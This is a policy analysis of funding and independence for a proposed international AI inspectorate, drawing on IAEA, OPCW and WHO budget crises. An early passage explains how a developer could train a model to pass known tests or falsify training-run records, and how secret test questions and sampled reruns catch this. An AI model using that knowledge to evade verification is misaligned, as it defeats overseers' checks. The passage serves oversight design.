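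| Test models | Secret test questions; staff who interpret results; enough computing for repeat tests | Extra computing; specialist testers; published tests |
| Analyse evidence | Case files; the open-source database; analysts who compare sources | Satellite images; translation; tips from governments |
| Draw conclusions | All of it | Advice from outside experts, on the record |
| Write test methods | The final text; staff who try methods out | Drafts and trial results from institutes, universities and companies |

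The body must own its secret test questions because a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep parts of their test suites secret from developers and other states. An international body would have the same reason to keep some of its questions secret from its members' institutes.

The rule is hard to apply in a few cases, including advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the Scientific Advisory Board, so the body could not replace its supplier. It could not fully test the chips either, because examining the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip destroys it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate monitoring devices, which manufacturers could make with older methods that both sides can inspect. The body would still rely on chips it can't fully check,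 and it should say so in its findings.

The body also can't own national intelligence agencies, though they may be the best way to find a hidden data centre, and states often withhold details to protect their sources. The body could use a tip as a reason to investigate, then base its finding on evidence its own staff had confirmed. It could probably get no more than joint control of a neutral data centre, because no company would leave its model on machines that the body alone controlled.

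### Can a small body own enough to matter?

A sceptic could say that this is unrealistic. The leading developers have far more staff and computing power than any inspectorate would, and their methods change quickly, so a small in-house team might endorse work it doesn't really understand.

The objection is strongest if checking a training run means repeating all of it. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 chips for three months. At an assumed rental price of €3 per chip per hour, repeating the run would cost about €66 million, and repeating a twentieth of it about €3.3 million.

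Rerunning a random sample of the developer's records can also often catch falsification. Suppose the developer divides its records of the run into 100 segments and falsifies five. If the body reruns 20 at random, it has about a 68% chance of picking at least one false segment. With ten false segments, the chance rises to about 90%. The developer must fix its records before it learns which segments the body will choose. It can do so with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that reveals nothing about a record but lets the body check later whether anyone has changed it. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment, which is too optimistic for now. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial reruns among the problems that still need research.

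Sampling therefore answers the objection's point about size, but not its point about understanding. If a new model has a dangerous ability that only its developer knows how to look for, rerunning old tests will not find it. The body needs at least a few people who could do the developer's work, and if it cannot hire them, it would do better to take on a narrower job. Harack and colleagues describe indirect verification, in which an international body checks whether national regulators apply agreed standards, much as in civil aviation. This would need fewer inspectors and less computing, but it gives other states less reliable information. In their report, the researchers take no position on which approach is better, or on whether an international body is desirable at all.

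### A budget of €100 million

The example body will verify directly. Every figure in its budget is an assumption.

| Item | Cost per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | €40 million | 200 people at an average of €200,000, including pensions and allowances |
| Computing for tests | €25 million | Evaluations, repeat tests and partial reruns |
| Secure laboratory and instruments | €15 million | Protected rooms, monitoring devices and their maintenance |
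| Inspections | €10 million | Travel, shipping and interpreters, but not inspectors' pay |
| Administration | €10 million | Buildings, meetings, translation and audit |

The OPCW is the closest real comparison in size. Its members approved €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and planned 210 inspections of chemical industry sites (OPCW, 2025). The 2025 draft budget had 471 fixed-term posts and €82.1 million for the regular programmes (OPCW, 2024), or about €174,000 per post in total, including pay. The example body would spend €500,000 per post, or €300,000 without the computing and the laboratory.

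€200,000 per employee is generous by the standards of an ordinary inspectorate. The OPCW's inspections programme had 147 posts and cost €23.1 million, so even if all of that had gone to staff, the average would have been about €157,000 per post.

The OPCW's staffing table, however, suggests that 200 staff is a small number for all five jobs. Only 211 of the OPCW's 471 posts were in its verification and inspection programmes, including 103 on inspection teams. Another 90 were in administration and 44 in the office for confidentiality and security. In the same proportions, the example body would have about 90 people for the technical work, including 44 inspectors, and it could hardly cut back on security to add more because it would handle unreleased AI models.

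Britain's AI Security Institute gives a better idea of what testing costs. Plans published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) would give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, or about €77 million and then €70 million at an assumed €1.16 to the pound. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced an additional £120 million in October 2026. If that money is for three years, the institute will have about £100 million (€116 million) a year. That is more than the example body's whole budget, even though the institute doesn't have to inspect foreign data centres or host meetings of member states.

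The AI Security Institute also has help that doesn't appear in those sums. It reports more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The example body would have to pay for its computing from the €25 million line, unless someone donated it. At €3 per chip per hour, that would keep about 950 chips running all year. This is probably enough to test finished models and rerun samples of their training, but a few large investigations in the same year would use it up. Donors could easily provide much more than €25 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer a British biosecurity initiative about nine times that amount, up to £200 million, in credits for using their models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026).

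The budget leaves out the cost of inventing verification hardware and installing it around the world. The Scientific Advisory Board found that some experts thought reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it could not be done at all. Members would be wise to fund this development separately, since an overrun could otherwise use up the money for inspectors.

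### The pay gap

UN-style salaries fit comfortably within €200,000. The OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* estimated pay at $8,727 a month in 2026, or about $105,000 a year (€91,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro), for someone with at least five years' relevant experience after an advanced degree. The employer also pays for pensions, insurance and allowances. At the top of the scale, the head of the UN Development Programme has had a gross salary of $298,001 since January 2026, a figure OPCW (2026) cites in adjusting its own director-general's terms.

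AI companies compete for some of the same people by offering salaries, bonuses and shares. Total pay varies so much that any single market figure is a guess, but suppose an experienced AI researcher costs a company €600,000 a year. The table shows how the example body's staff costs change if it raises pay for some employees and keeps everyone else at €200,000.

| Who gets higher pay | Cost of 200 staff | Staff it can afford for €40 million |
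|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €40 million | 200 |
| 20 specialists at €600,000 | €48 million | 160 |
| 60 specialists at €400,000 | €52 million | 140 |
| 60 specialists at €600,000 | €64 million | 80 |
| Everyone at €600,000 | €120 million | 66 |

Paying 60 specialists market salaries would cost an extra €24 million, almost as much as the whole computing budget. If members refused to raise the overall budget, the body would shrink to 80 people, with 60 specialists and 20 people to do everything else.

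Support staff cost less than the €200,000 average, which leaves more money for other staff. About 37% of the OPCW's posts are in the general service grades. If 75 of the example body's staff cost €100,000 each, it could spend €260,000 on each of the other 125 without changing the total. That would help it recruit engineers from universities and governments, but €260,000 is still less than half the assumed market price.

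Some skilled people will accept lower pay. The AI Security Institute has recruited staff with experience at leading AI companies, and it offers them access to models before release, which few other employers outside those companies can offer. Governments and companies could also lend specialists and keep paying them, but that again raises the problem of other organizations' employees deciding the body's findings.

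Employment rules could widen the gap beyond the difference in salaries. The OPCW limits professional staff to seven years' service. If the example body applied that limit to all its staff, it would have to replace at least 28 people a year. A limit keeps skills current, but it also means more inspectors will seek work at companies they have inspected. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors who see sensitive material might have to agree not to work for any state or important AI company for some years. Few people would accept that without compensation. If ten assessors left each year and the body paid each of them €200,000 a year during a two-year ban, it would eventually spend €4 million a year on former staff.

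The own-or-borrow rule suggests paying market salaries to the specialists who choose the tests, interpret the results and judge what suppliers provide. The body doesn't need to pay market salaries to all 60 specialists if it can borrow some of them and check their work. If 20 need market pay, the extra cost is €8 million a year, which members could probably fund. They might find it harder to accept that a model tester would earn more than the director general.

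## Securing dues and surviving non-payment

Dues are the usual remedy for donor control, and WHO's members chose that remedy when they agreed to raise theirs. If country A pays €25 million of the example body's €100 million as dues, it can't forbid the body to spend that money on inspecting country A's companies.

Country A can still press the other members to keep the whole budget small, and it can pay its share late or not at all. The IAEA and the OPCW have had both problems.

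### Budgets that stand still

Carlson and Tilemann trace the habit of freezing budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors that started consulting in the 1960s, when international organisations were gaining members quickly. The group was understandably worried because each new member usually had one vote but paid little. In the 1980s it began to impose zero real growth across the UN system, whatever an agency's role, and later moved to the stricter zero nominal growth.

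Supporters of a freeze expect efficiency to make up the difference, but the savings that the IAEA secretariat identified for 2026–27 came to €4.4 million, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million that the freeze removed. In May 2026, the European Union warned that repeated freezes "entail real cuts" while the amount of nuclear material under inspection keeps growing, but in the same statement it accepted the frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus".

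The OPCW's members have also limited its budget. They held it at about €75 million for several years up to 2010 and approved €82.9 million for 2026, only about a tenth more. Euro-area prices rose by well over a third in between, so the 2026 budget buys roughly a fifth less. Part of that decline is reasonable, because states have finished destroying their declared stockpiles and inspectors no longer have to monitor the work.

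Suppose the example body's members freeze its budget at €100 million for ten years while its costs rise by 3% a year.

| Year of the freeze | Budget | Cost of the original programme | What the budget buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 million | €103.0 million | €97.1 million |
| 3 | €100 million | €109.3 million | €91.5 million |
| 5 | €100 million | €115.9 million | €86.3 million |
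| 10 | €100 million | €134.4 million | €74.4 million |

The gap is only €3 million in the first year, but by the tenth the body has lost more than a quarter of its purchasing power. It can then afford 149 of its original 200 staff if it spreads the cuts evenly, but only 72 if it protects its computing, laboratory, inspections and administration. The result depends heavily on inflation. The final budget would buy €82 million of the original programme at 2% inflation, and €69 million at 3.8%, the rate behind the IAEA's cut.

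A budget freeze would let governments weaken an AI body's inspections without speaking against them. Donors could then offer to fill the gap and choose which work to fund. A better default is a budget that rises automatically with an agreed price index unless two-thirds of the members vote to stop it. Supporters of a freeze would then have to find a majority, which they do not have to do at the IAEA. Large payers may object that they are losing control of their spending, but they would keep full control over any growth beyond inflation.

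### The IAEA's cash shortages

An agency can't spend even a generous budget until its members pay their dues. In September 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that members owed more than €200 million and that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*, 44% of members were behind, including the largest contributors, and Grossi could name only one similar episode, in 1995. Members responded, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

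The shortage returned in 2025. When Grossi reported serious cash problems that November, the EU (2025) pointed out that all its member states had paid in full. According to the 2025 accounts, members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the year's dues. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. Grossi gave a larger figure in 2023, but that was a September total, which includes bills that many members pay before the new year.

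In June 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The EU (2026) told the Board that more than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including some of those with the largest bills. The agency's formula assigns about 25% of dues to the United States (roughly €110 million) and about 19% to China (roughly €85 million). Carlson and Tilemann write that both countries have increasingly failed to pay on time, and they call the delays "bullying behaviour".

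That may be too harsh for part of the American delay. Since the 1980s the United States has paid many of its international dues late in the calendar year, from the federal budget that begins in October. This makes a shortage each summer almost inevitable. If members owing 55% of the dues pay in January and two members owing the other 45% wait until October, the cash lasts 6.6 months, to about the third week of July. Actual payments are less regular, but an agency in this position can run short of money without anyone intending to put pressure on it.

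The agency did not shut down in August. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reported that its inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant on 12–15 September, and that in November the agency told members it was ready to resume its other inspections in Iran at short notice. This doesn't mean the June warning was false or the shortage was over. Carlson and Tilemann still described the crisis as ongoing on 9 September, and an agency short of cash would probably cut almost everything else before an inspection in Iran.

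In 2023, Grossi publicly thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through September. The arrangement was sensible, but it left the agency dependent on the goodwill of one of the countries whose dues it was waiting for.

### The OPCW's December pause

The OPCW's crisis in November 2026 had a simpler cause. Its new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the annual conference on 23 November that a quarter of the €83 million budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) quotes an email in which she told staff that the largest payer had not yet paid its full dues for the year. That payer is the United States, and a 22% share of the budget would be about €18 million, so it could account for most of the roughly €20 million missing.

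News reports gave two dates for a suspension, which seem to refer to a pause already ordered for December and a possible halt in January that payment could still prevent. According to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026), Dallafior said she had ordered every part of the secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December, to take stock and revise the plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reported her warning that operations might stop from 1 January if the money did not come.

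The pause could interrupt the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The country's previous ruler, Bashar al-Assad, kept using chemical weapons after declaring and giving up a stockpile, and the new government has been helping inspectors deal with what he left. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An inspectorate can reschedule a routine factory visit fairly easily, but a country like Syria may not stay safe and cooperative until the money arrives.

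An AI body could lose time in the same way. If a developer agreed in December to let inspectors examine a new model but they could not travel until April, the developer might have released or replaced the model by then.

### The removal of José Bustani

The United States, the OPCW's largest payer, had used its position much more directly in 2002. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the organisation since it opened in 1997. In 2000 the members, including the United States, unanimously gave him a second term, to run until 2005. By early 2002 the American government wanted him removed. It asked Brazil to recall him, and John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of arms control, pressed him to resign, but Bustani refused.

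The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging finances, demoralising his staff, being confrontational and seeking inappropriate roles for the organisation. The last charge partly concerned his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. American officials argued that this interfered with the UN Security Council's effort to return inspectors to Iraq. Their argument had some merit, because Iraq might have offered the OPCW's routine inspections as a substitute for the more intrusive ones that the Council demanded.

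Bustani believed that Iraq was the real reason for his removal. If it had joined the Convention and admitted his inspectors, the American case for war would have been weaker. He also said he had angered Washington by insisting on inspecting American sites under the same rules as everyone else's. He blamed the organisation's financial trouble on frozen budgets and late payments. Bolton told The New York Times in 2013 that Bustani was removed for incompetence.

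The Americans first sought a vote of no confidence in Bustani from the Executive Council. In March 2002 the motion received 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, but it needed the support of two-thirds of the Council's 41 members. They then called a special session of the full conference. According to press reports at the time, they also warned that the United States might withhold its dues, 22% of the budget, if Bustani stayed. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Only votes for or against counted towards the required two-thirds majority, so the votes of a third of the organisation's roughly 145 members were enough to remove him.

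Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In Judgment 2232, of July 2003, the Tribunal set aside his dismissal and ordered the OPCW to pay him for the rest of his term, minus other earnings, plus €50,000 in moral damages. The judges reasoned that letting members end an appointment whenever they liked would mean "rendering officials vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence. Bustani had received no such hearing. He was not reinstated, because the members had appointed a successor in 2002.

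The ruling doesn't settle whether he was a good manager. The American charges might have been partly true, and many governments without a stake in Iraq voted to remove him or declined to defend him. But the tribunal's point holds either way, because nobody independent examined the charges before the vote.

The United States made its case against Bustani openly and won a vote, which would ordinarily count as legitimate influence rather than capture. But it had also threatened to withhold its dues, so members who found the charges unconvincing still had to consider whether keeping him was worth losing more than a fifth of the budget. The episode shows that a large payer could help to remove the head of an inspectorate. The vote does not show whether the OPCW's later inspections became gentler towards the United States.

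An AI body's head could face similar pressure after opening an investigation into a leading company. The founding treaty should therefore allow dismissal only for grave misconduct, after an independent hearing, and by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The two-thirds rule would have required about 97 votes at the OPCW in 2002, instead of 48. A single, non-renewable term would also help, because a director hoping for a second term has a reason to avoid offending large contributors. These rules would make it harder to remove a mediocre director, but that drawback seems acceptable for an inspectorate.

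### Can withholding dues make a body less wasteful?

Some governments and commentators defend withholding dues as the only discipline that works. They argue that a large payer has only one vote among many, and that officials will always find reasons to keep programmes that benefit them. In their view, reports and speeches change little, but officials take notice when the money runs out.

This argument has some historical support. In 1985 the US Congress limited American payments to the UN until large payers had more say over its budget. The next year the General Assembly adopted a procedure that relied on consensus, which gave large payers something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay old debts in return for reforms that included a lower American share, and the 22% ceiling followed. Withholding helped to win both changes, but they mostly concerned who controls the budget and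 who pays for it. They are much weaker evidence that the UN then spent its money better.

The IAEA is a useful test of the claim that members withhold dues in response to waste, because its recent shortages coincided with a good financial record. Its external auditor gave its 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, and the agency used 99.8% of its regular budget. The EU welcomed both as signs of good management. Neither rules out waste, since an unqualified opinion means that the accounts are fair, not that every project was worthwhile, and a badly run agency can also spend its whole budget. But anyone who attributes the arrears to waste should be able to identify specific examples.

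The governments concerned have also had other ways to object. They negotiated the IAEA's budget, obtained a freeze and then let the budget pass. A government that withholds its dues afterwards gets a second chance to cut spending, this time without having to persuade anyone. It also has little control over what gets cut. A secretariat without cash stops what it can stop quickly, often travel and new contracts, and may go on paying for a poor programme that has permanent staff. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, points out that the State Department had identified the two agencies affected by the reported American limits as directly advancing American security and economic interests.

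A member can best defend withholding its dues when it announces the decision in advance, ties it to a specific reform and pays once the reform is made. Withholding would be hardest to defend at an AI inspectorate, because other members could rarely tell whether the member was protesting waste or an inspection finding. A member with a real complaint should be able to demand an outside audit and have the members vote on the results, but it should keep paying in the meantime.

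### Penalties for late payers

The standard penalty is loss of voting rights, and Carlson and Tilemann judge that it has been enough to deter prolonged default at the IAEA. But a member has to pay very little to keep its vote. A member responsible for a quarter of the example body's dues could fall almost €50 million behind over two years and still vote. In 1999 the United States paid the UN just enough to keep its vote in the General Assembly. The rule is also difficult to apply to a great power. When the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for peacekeeping in the 1960s and their arrears passed the limit, the Assembly went without formal votes for most of a session to avoid deciding whether the two could take part.

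States with leading AI companies would care about votes on inspection methods, so the penalty of losing a vote might work better at an AI body than at most others. It would have to apply much sooner, because developers release several generations of models in two years. Members could automatically lose their votes after six months of non-payment, with an exception for poor countries in genuine difficulty. The treaty would also have to keep non-voting members open to inspection. Otherwise a government could stop paying in order to get its companies out of inspections.

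Publicity is a milder penalty and costs almost nothing. The CTBTO, which monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests, regularly publishes a list of the states that have paid in full. Its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) for 31 May listed Germany, Japan and Kenya but not China. Such a list probably has little effect on a government that is withholding on purpose, but it can prompt one that is merely late to pay sooner. It also helps outsiders judge a body's decisions. If a large payer's arrears grow in the months after an inspection of one of its companies, journalists can ask why.

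### Reserves and longer budgets

A working capital fund pays the bills while dues are late. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed increasing its fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. EU governments support the increase, and members are due to discuss the details in 2027. The larger fund would help with ordinary delays, but it would hold less than a third of what members owed in the 2025 accounts. In the earlier example, where the two largest payers wait until October, cash would run out in August instead of July.

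A reserve also has to be refilled. If members contribute to it according to their shares of the dues, the two largest payers must supply more than two-fifths of the money that protects the agency against their own non-payment. An AI body should ask for the full reserve before its first inspection, when no payer has a finding to resent. The reserve would need to cover more than a month's spending, because a government that withholds dues over a finding can hold out longer than one that pays late because of its financial year.

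Badly written financial rules can make a shortage worse. The UN's rules have required it to credit unspent money back to members, even when the money went unspent because dues arrived late or not at all. At a budget committee meeting recorded in the UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, a senior official warned that the UN's own cash would last only to mid-August 2026 and asked members to pay or overhaul the rules. Around the start of July, members took a step that Human Rights Watch's *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026) called important for averting financial ruin. A new AI body could avoid this problem by putting any surplus in its reserve, instead of crediting it to members, until the reserve is full.

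It should also decide in advance what to cut when money runs short. Suppose the example body is €20 million short in October and its director has to postpone one of two inspections, one of which is in the country that has not paid. Postponing that inspection looks like giving in to the country, but going ahead with it may look like retaliation. If the members have already agreed to cut conferences, publications and new equipment before inspections, the director has fewer such decisions to make and justify.

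Multi-year budgets give less protection than they may appear to. The IAEA already plans two years at a time, but this did not ensure that members paid. Many parliaments approve money one year at a time, so a government's promise for year four may not be binding. A longer budget can also lock in a funding freeze. Its main advantage is that it gives governments fewer chances to demand cuts because they disliked an inspection. For an AI body, a four-year budget adjusted for inflation would be worth having, provided members could add money when the technology changed.

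### A lower ceiling on any one share

Penalties and reserves deal with non-payment after it happens, while a lower ceiling on each member's share of the budget reduces the damage in advance. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) attributes a significant part of the UN's financial trouble to its reliance on very few countries. Suppose the example body's two largest payers would owe €25 million and €19 million under the IAEA's formula, leaving €56 million for the other members. With a 15% ceiling, the two would owe €15 million each and the others would owe €70 million (25% more). With a 10% ceiling, the others would owe €80 million (43% more than the original €56 million).

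A 15% ceiling departs further from capacity to pay and gives a discount to the countries that profit most from AI. These objections might be decisive at a large organisation, but the example body is small enough to get around them. A dozen other rich members could cover the extra €14 million for a little over €1 million each, leaving poor members' bills unchanged. Governments that want independent inspections of American and Chinese companies should be willing to pay that much.

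The ceiling would also weaken threats to withhold dues. If the largest payer withheld €15 million over an investigation, the other members could replace the money for a year or two during the dispute. But that country could still keep inspectors away from its companies' models, and the other members would find its cooperation much harder to replace.

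## Accepting voluntary contributions without giving up priorities

A body whose members freeze their dues or pay them late can still grow if donors offer it money. WHO has accepted voluntary contributions for so long that they now pay for most of its work. In the 1970s, dues supplied three-quarters of its revenue. The World Health Assembly held dues to zero real growth from the early 1980s and to zero nominal growth from 1993. By then voluntary contributions were already the larger source, as Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer (2023) recount in *Flexibly funding WHO?*.

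Published figures for what happened next often disagree because some give the dues as a share of WHO's base budget and others as a share of its total budget. The base budget covers WHO's regular programmes. The total budget also includes polio eradication, emergencies and some special programmes, most of which depend on separate appeals to donors. For 2020–21 members owed about $957 million, or 16% of the $5.84 billion total they had approved. Donations during the COVID-19 pandemic then raised the total received to $8.0 billion, which reduced the dues' share to 12%. None of the extra money went to the base budget. The same dues equalled 22% of the base budget first approved for 2022–23.

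A few donors supply most of the rest. Iwunna and colleagues cite an estimate that nine donors provide over 60% of WHO's financing. The Gates Foundation, which has no vote in the Assembly, gave $752 million in specified contributions for 2020–21, nearly four-fifths of what all member states combined owed in dues.

### What earmarked money pays for

Iwunna and colleagues built a dataset from WHO's audited accounts and donor lists for 2010 to 2021 to find out who funds it and how freely it can spend the money. They sorted voluntary contributions by donor and type. Specified contributions, the most restricted type, grew from $2.65 billion in 2010–11 to $6.22 billion in 2020–21. Unrestricted core contributions grew only from $235 million to $285 million, and fell as low as $148 million in between. Thematic contributions rose from $14 million to $480 million.

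Donors gave much more voluntary money over the decade, but they did not become more restrictive. The share they specified barely changed, from 91% to 89%.

This is good evidence of how donors restrict their money, but little evidence of whether those restrictions change WHO's decisions. A specified grant may pay for work WHO would have done anyway, and the dataset can't separate those grants from the ones that diverted WHO from its priorities. It also leaves out money that reaches WHO indirectly, for example when the Gates Foundation funds the vaccine alliance Gavi and Gavi funds WHO. The study recommends more interviews with donors, because financial accounts don't explain why donors prefer to earmark.

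*Who's leading WHO?* (2025), a study from Queen Mary University of London, examines what the Gates Foundation's grants to WHO paid for. The researchers found 640 grants to WHO between 2000 and 2024 in the foundation's public database of more than 36,000 grants, and coded them by disease and activity. An earlier version of the work, Kennedy and Thakrar's *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022*, found that the foundation had earmarked every grant it made to WHO. The table uses the figures that BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, released for the 2025 study. The categories overlap, since a polio vaccination project counts in three of them.

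| Purpose of the grants, 2000–2024 | Amount | Share of $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | over 80% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | almost 60% |
| Vaccines and related projects | $2.9 billion | over 50% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37.4 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $11.8 million | 0.2% |

Less than 1% of the money went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74% of deaths worldwide. The study concludes that subjects donors like get more than they need and others get too little. It puts much of the blame on member states, which let dues stagnate for four decades and left WHO with little choice.

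The grants clearly show the foundation's priorities, but not what WHO would have done with unrestricted money. Polio illustrates the difficulty. The researchers note that malaria and HIV do far more harm. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the foundation gave much less for them, with $297 million for mosquito-borne diseases and $240 million for sexually transmitted infections. But the World Health Assembly adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, long before these grants. Eradication also costs most per case near the end, when few cases remain, so current deaths are a poor guide to its value.

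More worryingly, the researchers claim that when the foundation and the other large donors all neglect a subject, it becomes a "pocket of poverty" in WHO's budget. This is plausible and fits Sridhar and Woods's comparison of how WHO spent its dues and its gifts in 2008–09. Testing it properly would require adding up every donor's grants by subject, but the study covered only one foundation.

The figures do show that WHO depends on the foundation, which supplied 56.5% of its polio funding in 2022–23, according to CIDRAP. In 2017 the Assembly noted "with great concern" how much WHO relied on polio money, and asked for a plan to protect its other work when the campaign winds down. The foundation told CIDRAP that governments should have the main responsibility for funding WHO and that it hoped its own share would shrink.

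Neither study documents a case in which WHO changed technical advice to please a donor. Showing that would require drafts, minutes or testimony from people who were in the room.

Earmarking can also leave an organization short of money for salaries even when its budget looks well funded. In September 2024, 89% of WHO's base budget was funded, according to WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). By May 2025, WHO was reporting a gap of $210 million against the approved budget but $317 million for the salaries of existing staff. The main reason it gave was that most of the available money was tightly earmarked.

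The shortfall for one activity can exceed the body's overall shortfall because surplus money reserved for one purpose can't be spent on another. Suppose the example body needs €10 million for inspections and €10 million for training courses. Donors give €15 million, of which €12 million is reserved for courses. The body is €5 million short overall, but inspections are €7 million short while courses have €2 million more than they need.

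### WHO's attempt to raise its dues

In May 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed to raise dues to 50% of WHO's base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. According to PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022), members would pay more in steps, starting with a 20% increase in the 2024–25 budget. In return, a task group would recommend improvements in transparency and efficiency. An independent panel on pandemics had wanted dues to cover two-thirds of the base budget.

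WHO has usually presented the plan as a rise from 16% to 50%, but the 16% is a share of the total budget and the 50% is a share of the base budget. Dues started at 22% of the base budget. The table uses the base budget throughout and assumes that dues began at $957 million and rose by 20% twice.

| Two-year period | Dues | Base budget | Dues as a share of the base budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, as first approved | $957 million | $4.36 billion | 22% |
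| 2024–25 | $1,148 million | $4.97 billion | 23% |
| 2026–27, as first planned | $1,378 million | $5.3 billion | 26% |
| 2026–27, as approved | $1,378 million | $4.2 billion | 33% |

The first increase hardly changed the share because the base budget grew too. More than half of the share's later rise came from cutting the base budget. Members could reach the 50% target without paying more if they shrank that budget to $2.76 billion. An AI body's members should therefore set the target as a sum of money that rises with prices rather than as a percentage.

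Other published percentages are hard to reconcile with the table. *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* (Anderson, 2025) reports that dues would make up 40% of the new base budget, which is more than two 20% increases would produce. *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* (Center for Global Development, May 2026) gives 17% and describes this as a fall, but that figure seems to be a share of all WHO funding, not of the base budget.

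The Assembly approved the second increase without objection in May 2025, four months after the United States announced it would leave. Germany's delegate called dependence on a very few donors the organisation's highest financial risk. The increase was still small compared with the loss of American contributions of all kinds, which had ranged from $163 million to $816 million a year over the previous decade. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* put the increase at about $90 million a year. A 20% rise in dues would nominally be about $115 million, so the lower figure probably leaves out the American share.

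WHO had also launched an investment round, a campaign in which donors announce their gifts several years ahead, with a target of about $7.1 billion for 2025 to 2028. The Center for Global Development's *WHO Financing in 2024* urged WHO to prioritise flexible money, even if that meant raising less in total. A pledging event in May 2025 raised $170 million, including new money from China and first gifts from Mongolia and Cambodia. WHO then had about $2.7 billion of the $4.2 billion it needed for 2026–27. An organisation this short of money will find it hard to refuse gifts that come with conditions. Specified contributions rose from 87% of WHO's voluntary money in 2022–23 to 91% in 2025.

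Cuts followed quickly, and by 13 March 2026 WHO had lost 2,507 staff, as Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts*. It expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-year. In May the base budget was still $420 million short, and emergency operations were short a separate $553 million. Members had paid only 70% of their 2025 dues. The United States missed the Assembly for the first time, and EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports that members suspended its vote for 2027 over unpaid dues.

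In September WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organisation was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). He may be right about the cuts, because the budget is now much smaller. But WHO spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025, and the donors who might replace the United States have been slow to do so. *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that Germany's draft budget cuts global health spending while its WHO dues rise slightly. China has become the largest payer of dues, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

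Members will decide on the next increase in May 2027. If the base budget stays at $4.2 billion, reaching 50% by 2030–31 will take two more increases of about 23% each. If the other members also have to cover the American share, the two increases will have to be about 40% each.

The reform was a good idea, but it came very late. It took eight years and several votes, but the largest donor was able to leave in one year, which ended its dues as well as its gifts. A new AI body would do better to set high dues at the start and add gifts to them than to rely on gifts and hope to raise dues later.

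### Gifts to inspectorates

When an inspectorate accepts voluntary contributions, a donor can end up paying for an investigation of its rival. Health agencies don't face this problem, although a skewed health budget can leave people without care. Two inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW, have handled the problem in different ways.

The IAEA pays for routine inspections from dues but relies on donors for most of its nuclear security work. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that voluntary contributions supplied about 89% of the agency's nuclear security funding. In 2003, donors earmarked over 94% of those contributions for specific activities, so the agency could not move that money to what it considered most urgent. The amounts also changed from year to year, which made planning difficult. These figures are old, but the EU was still complaining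 about this reliance in 2026.

American officials, for their part, complained to GAO that the agency could not track how it used the money or measure what the work achieved. In response, the agency set up a system for reporting its spending, but it still did not measure results systematically. Donors earmark partly because they lack this kind of information. A donor that can't see what a general fund achieves will prefer to pay for something it can count.

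Inspections have also been less separate from gifts than the rule suggests. In 2004 the United States provided $45.3 million for safeguards in dues and voluntary cash combined, over 34% of the safeguards budget. It also gave technical support in kind. Members had just given that budget its first real increase in 20 years. GAO found that the agency had no systematic way of estimating its needs more than two years ahead, and so could not make a convincing case for more money. Gifts can make this worse by covering a shortage that members would otherwise have to notice.

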